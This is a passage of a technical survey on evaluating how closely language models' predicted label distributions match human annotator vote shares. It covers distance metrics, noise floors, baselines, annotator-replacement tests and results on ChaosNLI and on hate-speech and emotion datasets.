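Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether the model can distinguish contested items from clear ones, and entropy can help measure this. Entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when it is spread evenly. In their work on calibration, Baan and colleagues subtract the entropy of the human votes from the entropy of the model's distribution for each item. A negative difference indicates overconfidence, but the measure ignores which label is which. If 60% of people call our comment toxic and the model gives that label a 40% probability, the difference is zero.

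Another option is to correlate the two entropies across items or, for numerical ratings, the two variances. A high correlation means that the model's distributions tend to be more spread out on items where people disagree more. The amount of spread can still be wrong, because a model whose variances are all half the human ones has a perfect correlation. Having few human votes per item lowers the correlation because the observed variances are noisier. If only half of the variation in those variances reflects real differences between items, a model that predicts the true variances perfectly reaches a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

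Baan and colleagues also count how often the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the voters. RoBERTa, an older text classifier that they trained for the task, did this on 62% of ChaosNLI items from one source, while its top label matched the majority on 74%. This score doesn't measure the size of the gaps between labels, and it needs a rule for ties.

For ordered ratings, such as one to five stars, every measure so far has a blind spot. If everybody gives a film five stars, a model that predicts four stars and a model that predicts one star both have a total variation of 1. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities instead. With $F_q(k)$ for the model's probability of a rating of $k$ or lower and $F_\pi(k)$ for the human share, the distance is

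$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(F_q(k) - F_\pi(k)\bigr)^2,$$

which is 1 for the four-star prediction and 4 for the one-star prediction. Forecasters normally compute the score against one outcome at a time. Averaging it over an item's individual ratings gives this distance plus a term that depends only on the people, so both versions rank models identically. Some authors divide by $K-1$, which is one more convention to check.

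### The noise floor

All these comparisons use the votes of a sample of annotators, because nobody knows the true shares. Suppose that 80% of a population would call a comment toxic and that a perfect predictor outputs 0.8. If five people vote, all five say "yes" about 33% of the time, four do about 41% of the time, and three or fewer do the rest of the time. On average, the perfect predictor is 0.13 away from the observed share. With 100 annotators, it is still 0.03 away. This average distance is the noise floor. For a yes/no label with true "yes" share $\pi$ and $M$ votes, it is roughly $0.8\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/M}$, so halving it takes four times as many annotators.

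| Votes per item | Floor if the true share is 0.8 | Floor if the true share is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.040 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence is also above zero on average for a perfect predictor when the human distribution is estimated from a few votes. With five votes on the 80/20 comment, a perfect predictor averages 0.035 (using natural logarithms), almost as much as the 0.037 that the token probability of 0.84 scored against the 60/40 split. A reader who doesn't know the number of votes therefore can't tell whether such a score came from a perfect predictor or a badly overconfident one.

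With few votes, total variation can score a wrong prediction better than the correct one. If the true share of "yes" is 0.9, five out of five people say "yes" 59% of the time. Across all possible outcomes of five votes, a model that outputs 1.0 is on average 0.10 from the observed share, while a model that outputs the correct 0.9 is 0.12 away. Baan and colleagues call total variation a proper scoring rule, meaning that no prediction does better on average than the true probabilities. That holds when predictions are compared with the true shares, but not when they are compared with a handful of votes.

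Squared error has no such problem. For a yes/no label its expected value against the observed share $\hat\pi$ is

$$E\bigl[(q - \hat\pi)^2\bigr] = (q - \pi)^2 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{M}.$$

The second term is noise, and $\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)/(M-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of it. A researcher can therefore subtract this estimate for each item and average the results over the items. With five or fewer votes per item, this is a better choice than total variation.

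For other measures, researchers usually estimate the floor by splitting the annotators at random and measuring the distance between the two halves. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, did this on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The two halves of 50 votes differed by 0.158 in Manhattan distance, or 0.079 in total variation. Lail also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the annotators' distribution, and its predictions were off by about three times as much.

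The raw difference between halves overstates the floor because both halves are noisy, while a perfect predictor is not. For total variation, dividing the difference by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the approximate floor against one half, and dividing by 2 gives the floor against all the votes together. Dividing Lail's figure by $\sqrt{2}$ puts a perfect predictor about 0.056 from one half, so the model's error was more than four times the floor. If careless workers are equally common in both halves, the halves will contain similar errors, and the estimated floor will be too low.

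Lail also ran a test in which the truth was known exactly and there was no noise floor. The model read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted the distribution of 100 rolls. Its average Manhattan error was 0.53 when the description contained no information about the die's bias and 0.007 when the description was most informative. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 in the first case and 15 in the second. Predicting dice rolls is different from predicting human labels, but the result is a good reason to measure a model's error directly rather than rely on its stated confidence.

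### Baselines

A distance of 0.20 is hard to judge by itself. At least three simple predictors should appear beside the model: a uniform distribution, the majority label with a probability of 1, and the vote of one randomly chosen person, also with a probability of 1. Their strength depends heavily on the items:

| Item | Uniform | Majority label | One person's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
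| 80/20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 95/5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.095 |

When agreement is measured by average total variation distance from the true human shares, the uniform distribution scores well on a dataset of contested items, as happened in one comparison on textual inference, and the majority label scores well on a dataset of clear items. A model that beats only the weaker of these two baselines may have learned nothing about individual items. The majority label is only a reference point, because computing it requires the human votes a researcher would want to replace.

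A single person's vote is an easy baseline for a model's distribution to beat, because one vote can't express a split. Baan and colleagues used a harder baseline. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item and treated the share for each label as the prediction of a classifier about as good as one can realistically expect. RoBERTa made far more large errors than this human baseline. However, the 20 votes were among the 100 used for scoring, so the baseline looks about 18% closer than it would against 100 new votes.

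Another approach is to express the language model's quality as a number of human votes. Lail fitted a statistical model that starts from the language model's predicted distribution and updates it with the available human votes. The fit gave each prediction about as much weight as five votes. This number is more useful than a divergence for planning a study, because researchers can compare it directly with the cost of hiring five annotators.

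### Why calibration error misleads here

Expected calibration error is the most common test of a classifier's probabilities. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_J$ by their top probability and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average top probability there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

The formula shows why the oracle that Baan and colleagues built from the observed vote shares scored worse than an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy against majority labels is 1 in every bin, so its calibration error is 1 minus the average share of the top label, and this error rises as people disagree more.

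The calibration error can also fall sharply when the match with human votes improves only a little. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, dividing its log-scores by one constant to make its probabilities less extreme. The calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions but also fewer almost perfect ones, because scaling made the model less certain on clear items as well. Methods that correct probabilities using majority labels have the same problem.

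For vote shares, it is better to compute a distance on each item and report it with its noise floor, preferably including the spread of the distances as well as their average. A researcher who wants a calibration score, perhaps because only totals matter, can replace accuracy with the average vote share for the label being scored. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a calibration metric for labels that are probabilities. But the base-rate predictor would still get a perfect calibration score, so no calibration score can replace the distances.

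### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Many researchers have a more practical aim than matching a distribution. They want to know whether a model can do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or no:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model gives each item one label.
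2. Set one annotator aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's ($\rho^f$), and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's ($\rho^h$). Ties count for both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
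5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three people label a comment "yes", "yes" and "no", and the model answers "yes". If we set the third person aside, the other two agree with the model and not with the third person, so the model does better. If we set the first person aside, the other two are split, so the model and the first person tie.

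Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The models they examined failed in almost every case when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05 and passed in almost every case when it was above 0.3, so a pass is hard to interpret without the value of $\varepsilon$.

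The test uses only a model's top label, so passing it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always outputs the majority label. A model that gives 51% to the majority label on every item therefore does as well as one that reproduces every vote share.

A pass also doesn't guarantee that the model can tell items apart. In a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-v3, a small open model, passed on this criterion largely because its scores were similarly lopsided. Other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and failed. Across all four criteria in the dataset, Mistral-v3's scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the rarer scores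 more heavily in such cases.

The test needs people who label the same set of items, and many crowdsourced datasets lack them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The model passes if any increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably below 10%. On ChaosNLI the human alpha was 0.28, so the replacement could lower alpha by at most 0.07.

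Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned before answering. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, although choosing this way favors lucky results. CIFAR-10 images have known correct labels, so they were used to check whether passing matched accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

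Of the 71 passing models, 49 raised the panel's agreement, which is the more telling result for anyone who wants vote shares. A model that always gives the majority label also raises agreement, and it removes the variation that a soft label should record. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test that also fails models for raising agreement too much, but it still uses one label per item. They leave a test of whole distributions to future work. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because the allowance grows with disagreement and a model that answers at random can pass once alpha is below 0.1.

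### How pooled labels flatter a model

A popular shortcut is to combine the human ratings of each item into one label, such as their median, and measure how well the model agrees with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is unfair to compare this agreement with how well people agree with each other. The median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than any one person's rating, which can make a model appear as good as a person when it isn't.

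He and colleagues reanalyzed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the 200 messages where the ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha. He and colleagues also compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five, which gave 0.57. The difference of 0.06 was small enough to be chance. Agreement among the people was lower, at 0.40, but that figure compares individual ratings with each other rather than with a median.

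A fair reference isn't always enough, because selecting items on which people disagree also lowers the human score. On contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo led the held-out human by 0.43 in judging whether the summary covered the content. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a person in the model's place, using only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, that person led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Because an ordinary rater also showed a lead, the model's apparent superiority came from how the items were selected.

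Across all items, the best model from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, though the gap for code readability could be due to chance. The much newer Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. On the contested commit messages, they scored between 0.50 and 0.56, again above the human score of 0.40 and just below the fairer figure of 0.57.

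He and colleagues also propose a summary score that is 0 for random ratings and 1 for human raters. It gives more weight to items on which people agree, and none to items on which they disagree at least as much as random ratings would. This weighting makes sense for choosing a model to give verdicts, but it is wrong for estimating vote shares because it discards the most divided items.

### A target that moves

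Even a precise distance between model and human distributions is specific to the people asked and the question they answered. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested how much the question matters. In the study, 33 graduate students judged 720 conversations, each with two possible replies from a language model, in two formats. In one, students rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they said which reply was better and by how much. The same two students judged each conversation in both formats.

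Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the students disagreed about different items in each format. An item's disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its disagreement in the other, and the overlap between the two sets of most disputed items was 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

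Two annotators per item are too few to support a conclusion that strong. If half the items in a yes/no task had true splits of 50/50 and the rest 90/10, and two new people labeled each item on two occasions, disagreements on the two occasions would correlate at about 0.11, even though the items and the question stayed the same. In this study the same students returned, which should have raised the correlation if their opinions were stable. But they never repeated a format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency. It does show that total agreement can look the same when people disagree on different items.

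Disagreement between models was an even poorer guide to where people would disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared pairs of open models that are small by current standards, with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured disagreement by how predictable the two replies were to each model. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the students' was around 0.1.

The target distribution also depends on who the annotators are. A change of annotators probably explains some of the majority labels that changed when Nie and colleagues collected new votes for ChaosNLI, though the original labels were also based on only five votes per item. In Omar and colleagues' test on conversations rated for safety, four models passed against the full annotator pool, but three of them failed against its Latinx annotators alone.

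For a fair comparison, the model should be given the same task as the people whose votes it is meant to predict. The ChaosNLI votes, for example, are best guesses. If the model is instead asked what share of people "could accept" each label, a large distance between its answer and the votes might only reflect the difference between the two questions.

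## How close the match is on textual inference

In natural language inference, annotators label a hypothesis as entailment if it follows from a premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ChaosNLI in which the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." Of 100 annotators, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. The split probably depends on whether a reader takes "sorry" as a real apology or a figure of speech.

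ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, which keeps sampling noise low. Nie and colleagues measured this noise by collecting another 100 votes from new workers on 200 items from each part of the dataset. In the MNLI part, the old and new votes were 0.07 apart in Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence), so a model that scores 0.07 on these items is about as close to the original votes as a second crowd. A model that scores 0.30 is no closer than a uniform distribution, which puts a third of the probability on each label regardless of the text.

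The text classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 scored between 0.31 and 0.32 (lower is better), slightly worse than the uniform distribution. On the SNLI part, whose premises are photo captions, they scored between 0.22 and 0.24, better than the uniform distribution's 0.38.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

The first language models did not do much better. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested nine models, using token probabilities for some and 500 sampled answers per item for others. On the MNLI part, the later of two GPT-3 versions scored 0.37, worse than a uniform distribution. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model that had trained on inference tasks, scored 0.27. GPT-3 was badly overconfident. Its answers had an entropy below 0.1 on most items, while the human votes mostly had an entropy between 0.8 and 1.0.

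On the 100 items that divided people most, GPT-3's distance rose to 0.44. Stable Vicuna had the best score on these items, 0.19, but the lowest accuracy of the nine models. Lee and colleagues attribute its score to coincidence, because Stable Vicuna was unsure about nearly everything and these happened to be the items where people were split.

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They gave each model some solved examples and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. All six models were closer to the votes than the uniform distribution was, and larger models were closer than smaller ones, which had not been true of the classifiers from 2020. But even the best model was much further from the votes than a second crowd was. Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MNLI items where the largest model's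 answer differed from the label and found some ambiguity in every one, so accuracy against a single label is not very informative for these items.

### Adding experts' explanations

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 MNLI items and found that people can choose the same label for different reasons. A few written explanations might therefore help a model predict how a larger group's labels would divide. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 341 MNLI items that had both 100 votes in ChaosNLI and four labels with explanations from expert linguists.

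The researchers used two open models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Each model chose between options A, B and C, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over all six orders of the labels because models tend to favor the first option. In the version shown below, each prompt also included one expert's explanation, and they averaged the results over four explanations. They ended each explanation with a phrase such as "so I choose neutral" because the models sometimes took an explanation for "neutral" as support for "contradiction".

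The last two columns of the table show results for RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on each set of soft labels and tested on other ChaosNLI items. F1 measures how well its predictions match the majority label, and higher is better.

| Soft labels | KL from votes | JS distance | Total variation | Distance correlation | Classifier's F1 | Classifier's KL from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
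| ChaosNLI votes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.067 |
| Original single label | 9.288 | 0.422 | 0.435 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.867 |
| Original five votes | 1.242 | 0.281 | 0.295 | 0.795 | 0.604 | 0.096 |
| Four expert labels | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.688 | 0.589 | 0.197 |
| Uniform | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 | 0 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.434 | 0.292 | 0.342 | 0.593 | 0.472 | 0.125 |
| Mixtral with explanations | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.232 | 0.709 | 0.576 | 0.087 |
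| Llama 3 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.677 | 0.535 | 0.089 |
| Llama 3 with explanations | 0.214 | 0.237 | 0.254 | 0.802 | 0.621 | 0.085 |

Explanations helped Mixtral a lot and Llama 3 only slightly. They also added four human labels to the prompt, so these rows reflect both the model and the experts.

Even the rows without explanations show adjusted token probabilities, because Chen, Wang and colleagues divided the models' log-scores by a temperature of 20. If one label's log-score is 10 points above both of the others, its token probability is 99.99%, but at a temperature of 20 it becomes 45%. They report that they did not tune the temperature, and that the distances first fall and then rise as it increases. Part of the match therefore comes from their choice of temperature, and someone who used the raw probabilities should expect a worse match.

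The uniform distribution has a much lower KL divergence than the five original votes (0.364 against 1.242), although it contains no information about any item. This is because five votes often leave a label with a share of zero, which greatly increases KL divergence. The five votes are closer on the other two distances.

The comparison also understates how well five votes usually match the larger crowd, because ChaosNLI's MNLI items are ones on which the original five votes were split, and on many of them the larger crowd agreed. Five new votes would therefore be more representative. If the true split is 65/30/5, about as divided as the average item here, five new votes would have an average total variation of about 0.22 from ChaosNLI's 100 votes. Llama 3's distance of 0.260 is smaller than that of the original votes but probably larger than that of five new ones.

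Lail more recently estimated that each GPT-5.6 Terra prediction was worth about five votes, which supports the same conclusion. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained classifiers on random subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and found that about ten votes per item gave 87 to 95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence. Learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 votes per item.

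### Closeness and usefulness for training

The soft labels closest to the votes did not produce the most accurate classifier. With explanations, Mixtral's labels were closer to the votes than Llama 3's on both Jensen-Shannon distance and total variation, but the classifier trained on them had an F1 of 0.576, compared with 0.621 for Llama 3's. The five original votes were further away than either model's labels, and the classifier trained on them had an F1 of 0.604. A second classifier, BERT, also did better with Llama 3's labels than with Mixtral's.

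Chen, Wang and colleagues explain this with distance correlation, which measures whether items that have different human distributions also have different model distributions. Let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between the model's soft labels for items $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between the human ones. From each number, subtract its row average and its column average and add the overall average, which gives $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

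$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \,\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

A uniform distribution scores 0 because it is the same for every item. Llama 3's labels were all close to uniform, but their differences from item to item followed the human pattern better than Mixtral's did.

The table has seven sets of labels besides the uniform distribution and the ChaosNLI votes. Across these seven, F1 has a rank correlation of 0.75 with distance correlation and only 0.14 with closeness in Jensen-Shannon distance. Seven is a small sample, and the single labels don't fit the pattern, since they have the second-lowest distance correlation but gave a better F1 than Mixtral's labels, with or without explanations.

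F1 is also the wrong test for anyone who wants vote shares. The last column of the table measures how closely the trained classifier matched human votes, and the item-by-item distances of the training labels predicted this very well. The rank correlation between the KL divergence of the training labels and that of the resulting classifier is 0.96. So distance correlation is the better guide for choosing labels to train an accurate classifier, but item-by-item distance is better if the classifier has to output vote shares.

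Distance correlation can't replace the other measures, because it is unaffected by errors that change every item in the same way. A model gets a perfect 1 if it moves every human distribution halfway toward uniform, or if it swaps the probabilities of entailment and contradiction on every item.

### Generated explanations

Expert explanations cost more to collect than labels. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, had language models write the explanations for the same 341 items. In one condition, the prompt contained one generated explanation for each of the three labels, which required no human labels. In the other, it contained one generated explanation for each expert who had chosen a label, such as three for entailment and one for neutral when four experts split that way.

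| Total variation from votes | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Human explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Generated, no human labels | 0.310 | 0.275 |
| Generated, following expert labels | 0.266 | 0.226 |

(Llama 3's starting figure differs from the 0.260 above because the researchers used a different formula to turn log-scores into probabilities.)

Replacing the human explanations barely worsened the match as long as the human labels remained. Without those labels, GPT-4o improved only a little and Llama 3 got worse, probably because a prompt with one argument for each label leads a model to spread probability more evenly across the labels. Most of the benefit therefore depended on knowing which labels a few people had chosen.

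The content of the explanations still mattered. When Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced them with explanations of the same label for a different item, the match became clearly worse. Their quality, as judged by a person, seemed to matter much less. One annotator checked 1,581 generated explanations for 100 items, and the ones the annotator rejected worked as well as the accepted ones.

The method also works with ordinary crowd votes. When the explanations followed MNLI's original five votes, Llama 3's total variation was 0.275 and its distance correlation was 0.849, the highest in the study. The method still needs human labels, so it is most useful for datasets that already have a few votes per item.

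### Models that reason first

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on all three parts of ChaosNLI. They read the scores of the answer letters before and after each model wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning brought the distribution closer to the human votes in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the improvement was small. The average Jensen-Shannon figure fell by 8% on MNLI, 10% on SNLI and 15% on the task with two explanations. On MNLI, accuracy fell for five of the seven models.

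They then gave each model's reasoning to the other models to see whether the text or the model reading it had more influence. On MNLI, the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in how well the distribution matched the votes, while the model that answered accounted for 83%. The text explained just 4% of the variation in accuracy after half of the reasoning, and 65% after nine tenths. This fits the way such reasoning usually ends, by naming one answer.

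One weakness is that Chen, Hull and colleagues computed the distributions by dividing each label's log-score by the sum of the three log-scores. Log-scores of 20, 15 and 10 become 44%, 33% and 22%. Adding 100 to all three would leave the model's token probabilities unchanged, but the formula would give 35%, 33% and 32%. The spread therefore depends partly on the arbitrary overall level of each model's scores, which could make the model look more important than it is. They report consistent results with the standard conversion to probabilities, so the formula is less likely to explain the model's apparent importance.

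An example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026) shows that a model's reasoning can entirely miss a disagreement among human annotators. The premise describes economists tiring of clever analyses and turning to data collection, and the hypothesis says that "we all got tired of data collection and clever analyses". Annotators' votes were 45% entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The baseline model's reasoning included a step on alternative readings, yet it contained the sentence "There are no multiple valid interpretations here."

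### Pools of models as a crowd

Averaging different models might recover some of the variety that a single model lacks. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the exact instructions given to human annotators and treated each generated answer as one participant. They varied the answers by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of the same model, and pooling answers from distinct models.

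Pools of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but the models' judgments were idiosyncratic, and their patterns of disagreement differed from people's. Their explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models are useful for generating diverse annotations but should not simply replace human annotators when the variety of human judgment matters.

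A model distribution similar to the human one may be enough for soft labels, whatever explanations the models generate, but it isn't enough to show why people disagree.

### Whether models have seen the votes

ChaosNLI and its human votes have been public since 2020, so a model may have been trained on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues found no concrete evidence of this for Mixtral or Llama 3, but neither Mistral nor Meta has published its model's training data.

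Madaan and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and searched the training data for eight-token sequences from the test items. MNLI and SNLI overlapped heavily with the training data, probably because their premises come from public sources, but the overlap did not raise accuracy. The test covered the items' text and original labels, so it doesn't show whether a model has memorized vote counts.

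Llama 3.1 405B matched the ChaosNLI majority label on 69.7% of items and the original MNLI label on 64.0%. This difference is hard to explain if the model had mainly memorized the original labels. The model may judge the items as people do, or it may have seen the ChaosNLI votes.

The remaining errors are better evidence, because a model that could reproduce the votes from memory would have a distance near zero, and GPT-5.6 Terra's error was well above the noise floor. Partial exposure could still make the match look closer than it would be on new text, and this risk grows with each generation of models. A researcher could check this by collecting votes on sentence pairs written after a model's training ended, then comparing the model's errors on those pairs with its errors on ChaosNLI items on which annotators were similarly divided. At ChaosNLI's pay rates, 100 votes on each of 100 new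 items would cost at most $500.

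## How close the match is on emotion, hate speech and preference ratings

With 100 votes per item, ChaosNLI makes it fairly easy to tell a model's errors from noise in the votes. Datasets about emotion or offense usually have only three to five votes per item, and their items often have no correct answer.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on three such datasets in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* In the first, annotators decided whether posts from the social network Gab were hate speech. In the second, HelpSteer2, they chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The third, GoEmotions, consists of Reddit comments labeled with emotions, which the researchers turned into three yes/no questions: whether a comment expresses a positive emotion, a negative one, or an ambiguous one such as surprise. For each of the five tasks, the researchers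 drew 1,000 items at random and 200 divided items, on which at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority cast between a third and a half of the votes. Every item had at least four annotators.

The researchers used models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. At each size, an ordinary chat model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series did the same tasks. The researchers prompted the models with or without five worked examples, and took the probability either from a share the model stated or from the frequency of an answer in ten samples. This makes 60 combinations, although they skipped repeated sampling for the 671-billion-parameter models because of its cost. In every prompt, they included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider whether people would disagree.

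Two measures matter most here. The first is the average distance between the predicted and observed shares of "yes", which equals total variation for a yes/no label. The second is the correlation across items between the predicted and observed variances, where the variance is $p(1-p)$ for a "yes" share of $p$. This correlation measures how well a model predicts which items divide people.

### Stated shares against repeated sampling

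Stated shares were closer to the human votes than repeated sampling in 92.5% of 120 paired comparisons on random items and 98.3% on items that divided the human vote. They also had the higher correlation in 95% of comparisons. However, repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label about 72% of the time.

The size of the difference is easiest to see in one model. When Llama 3.3 70B answered directly and without examples, its results on random Reddit comments were:

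| Emotion | Distance, sampling | Distance, stated share | Correlation, sampling | Correlation, stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.291 | 0.221 | 0.006 | 0.241 |
| Negative | 0.367 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.409 |
| Ambiguous | 0.393 | 0.258 | 0.014 | 0.126 |

Part of this advantage comes from the wording of the sampling prompt, which asked how most annotators would label the post. A model that correctly estimated that 60% of people would say "yes" should answer "yes" all ten times, which gives a probability of 100%. The experiment therefore shows that the frequency of a model's guesses about the majority is a poor estimate of the vote share, but it didn't test sampling with a prompt that asks the model to label each post itself, as an annotator would.

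### Reasoning models and step-by-step prompts

Asking a chat model to reason step by step brought its stated shares closer to the human votes in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on items that divided annotators. The step-by-step prompt for hate speech also told the model to focus on how clear or ambiguous the post was, so that instruction may account for some of the improvement.

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on problems with checkable answers harms the prediction of disagreement, because their reasoning models beat the chat models in only 18% of comparisons on divided items. But in their results for individual models, the reasoning models were closer to the votes in 11 of 50 comparisons with chat models that reasoned step by step, and in 25 of 50 with chat models that answered directly. The 18% figure matches these results if each reasoning model has to beat both versions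 of the chat model.

The smaller reasoning models account for most of the losses. DeepSeek-R1, the largest, was trained on problems with checkable answers, while the four smaller ones were trained to imitate text that R1 had written. On items that divided annotators, R1 came closer to the human label probabilities than the matching chat model, DeepSeek-V3, in six of ten comparisons when V3 reasoned step by step and in seven of ten when it answered directly. The four smaller models beat step-by-step chat models in only five of 40 comparisons. One of the chat models, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1, had also had a stage of training on checkable answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using small imitation models to estimate human label probabilities, but weak evidence that training on checkable answers makes the estimates worse.

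On random items, the reasoning models' stated shares were closer to the annotators' than the better chat version's were in 62% of comparisons. The reasoning models tended to make more extreme predictions, which helps on items where annotators mostly agree and hurts on divided ones. Forcing them to think longer, by inserting the word "Wait" in place of the marker that ends their reasoning, seldom made a difference larger than chance.

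To find out why the two kinds of model differed, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning of R1 and V3 on the 40 Gab posts where their predictions were furthest apart. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, but V3 argued that people on the left could find such a post offensive.

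This explanation is plausible but rests on a small sample chosen for extreme differences. Considering more viewpoints also did not always improve predictions. The researchers found that chat models often reacted to surface features such as capital letters. No annotators called a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but a chat model predicted that 60% would and its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%. Another post expressed hostility to Muslims without vulgar language, and 75% of annotators called it hate speech. The reasoning model predicted 70% and the chat model 30%.

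In earlier tests on textual inference, reasoning moved models' distributions slightly closer to human votes. Those tests compared each model's token probabilities before and after reasoning, while Ni and colleagues compared different models. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes the evidence on reasoning as mixed.

### Worked examples and model size

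Adding five worked examples with their human vote shares to the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On random items, the examples brought predictions closer to the human votes in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, 13% for ambiguous emotions and none of the 15 for chatbot preferences. Ni and colleagues could not explain these differences, so a researcher who wants to add examples should test the prompt with and without them on the intended task.

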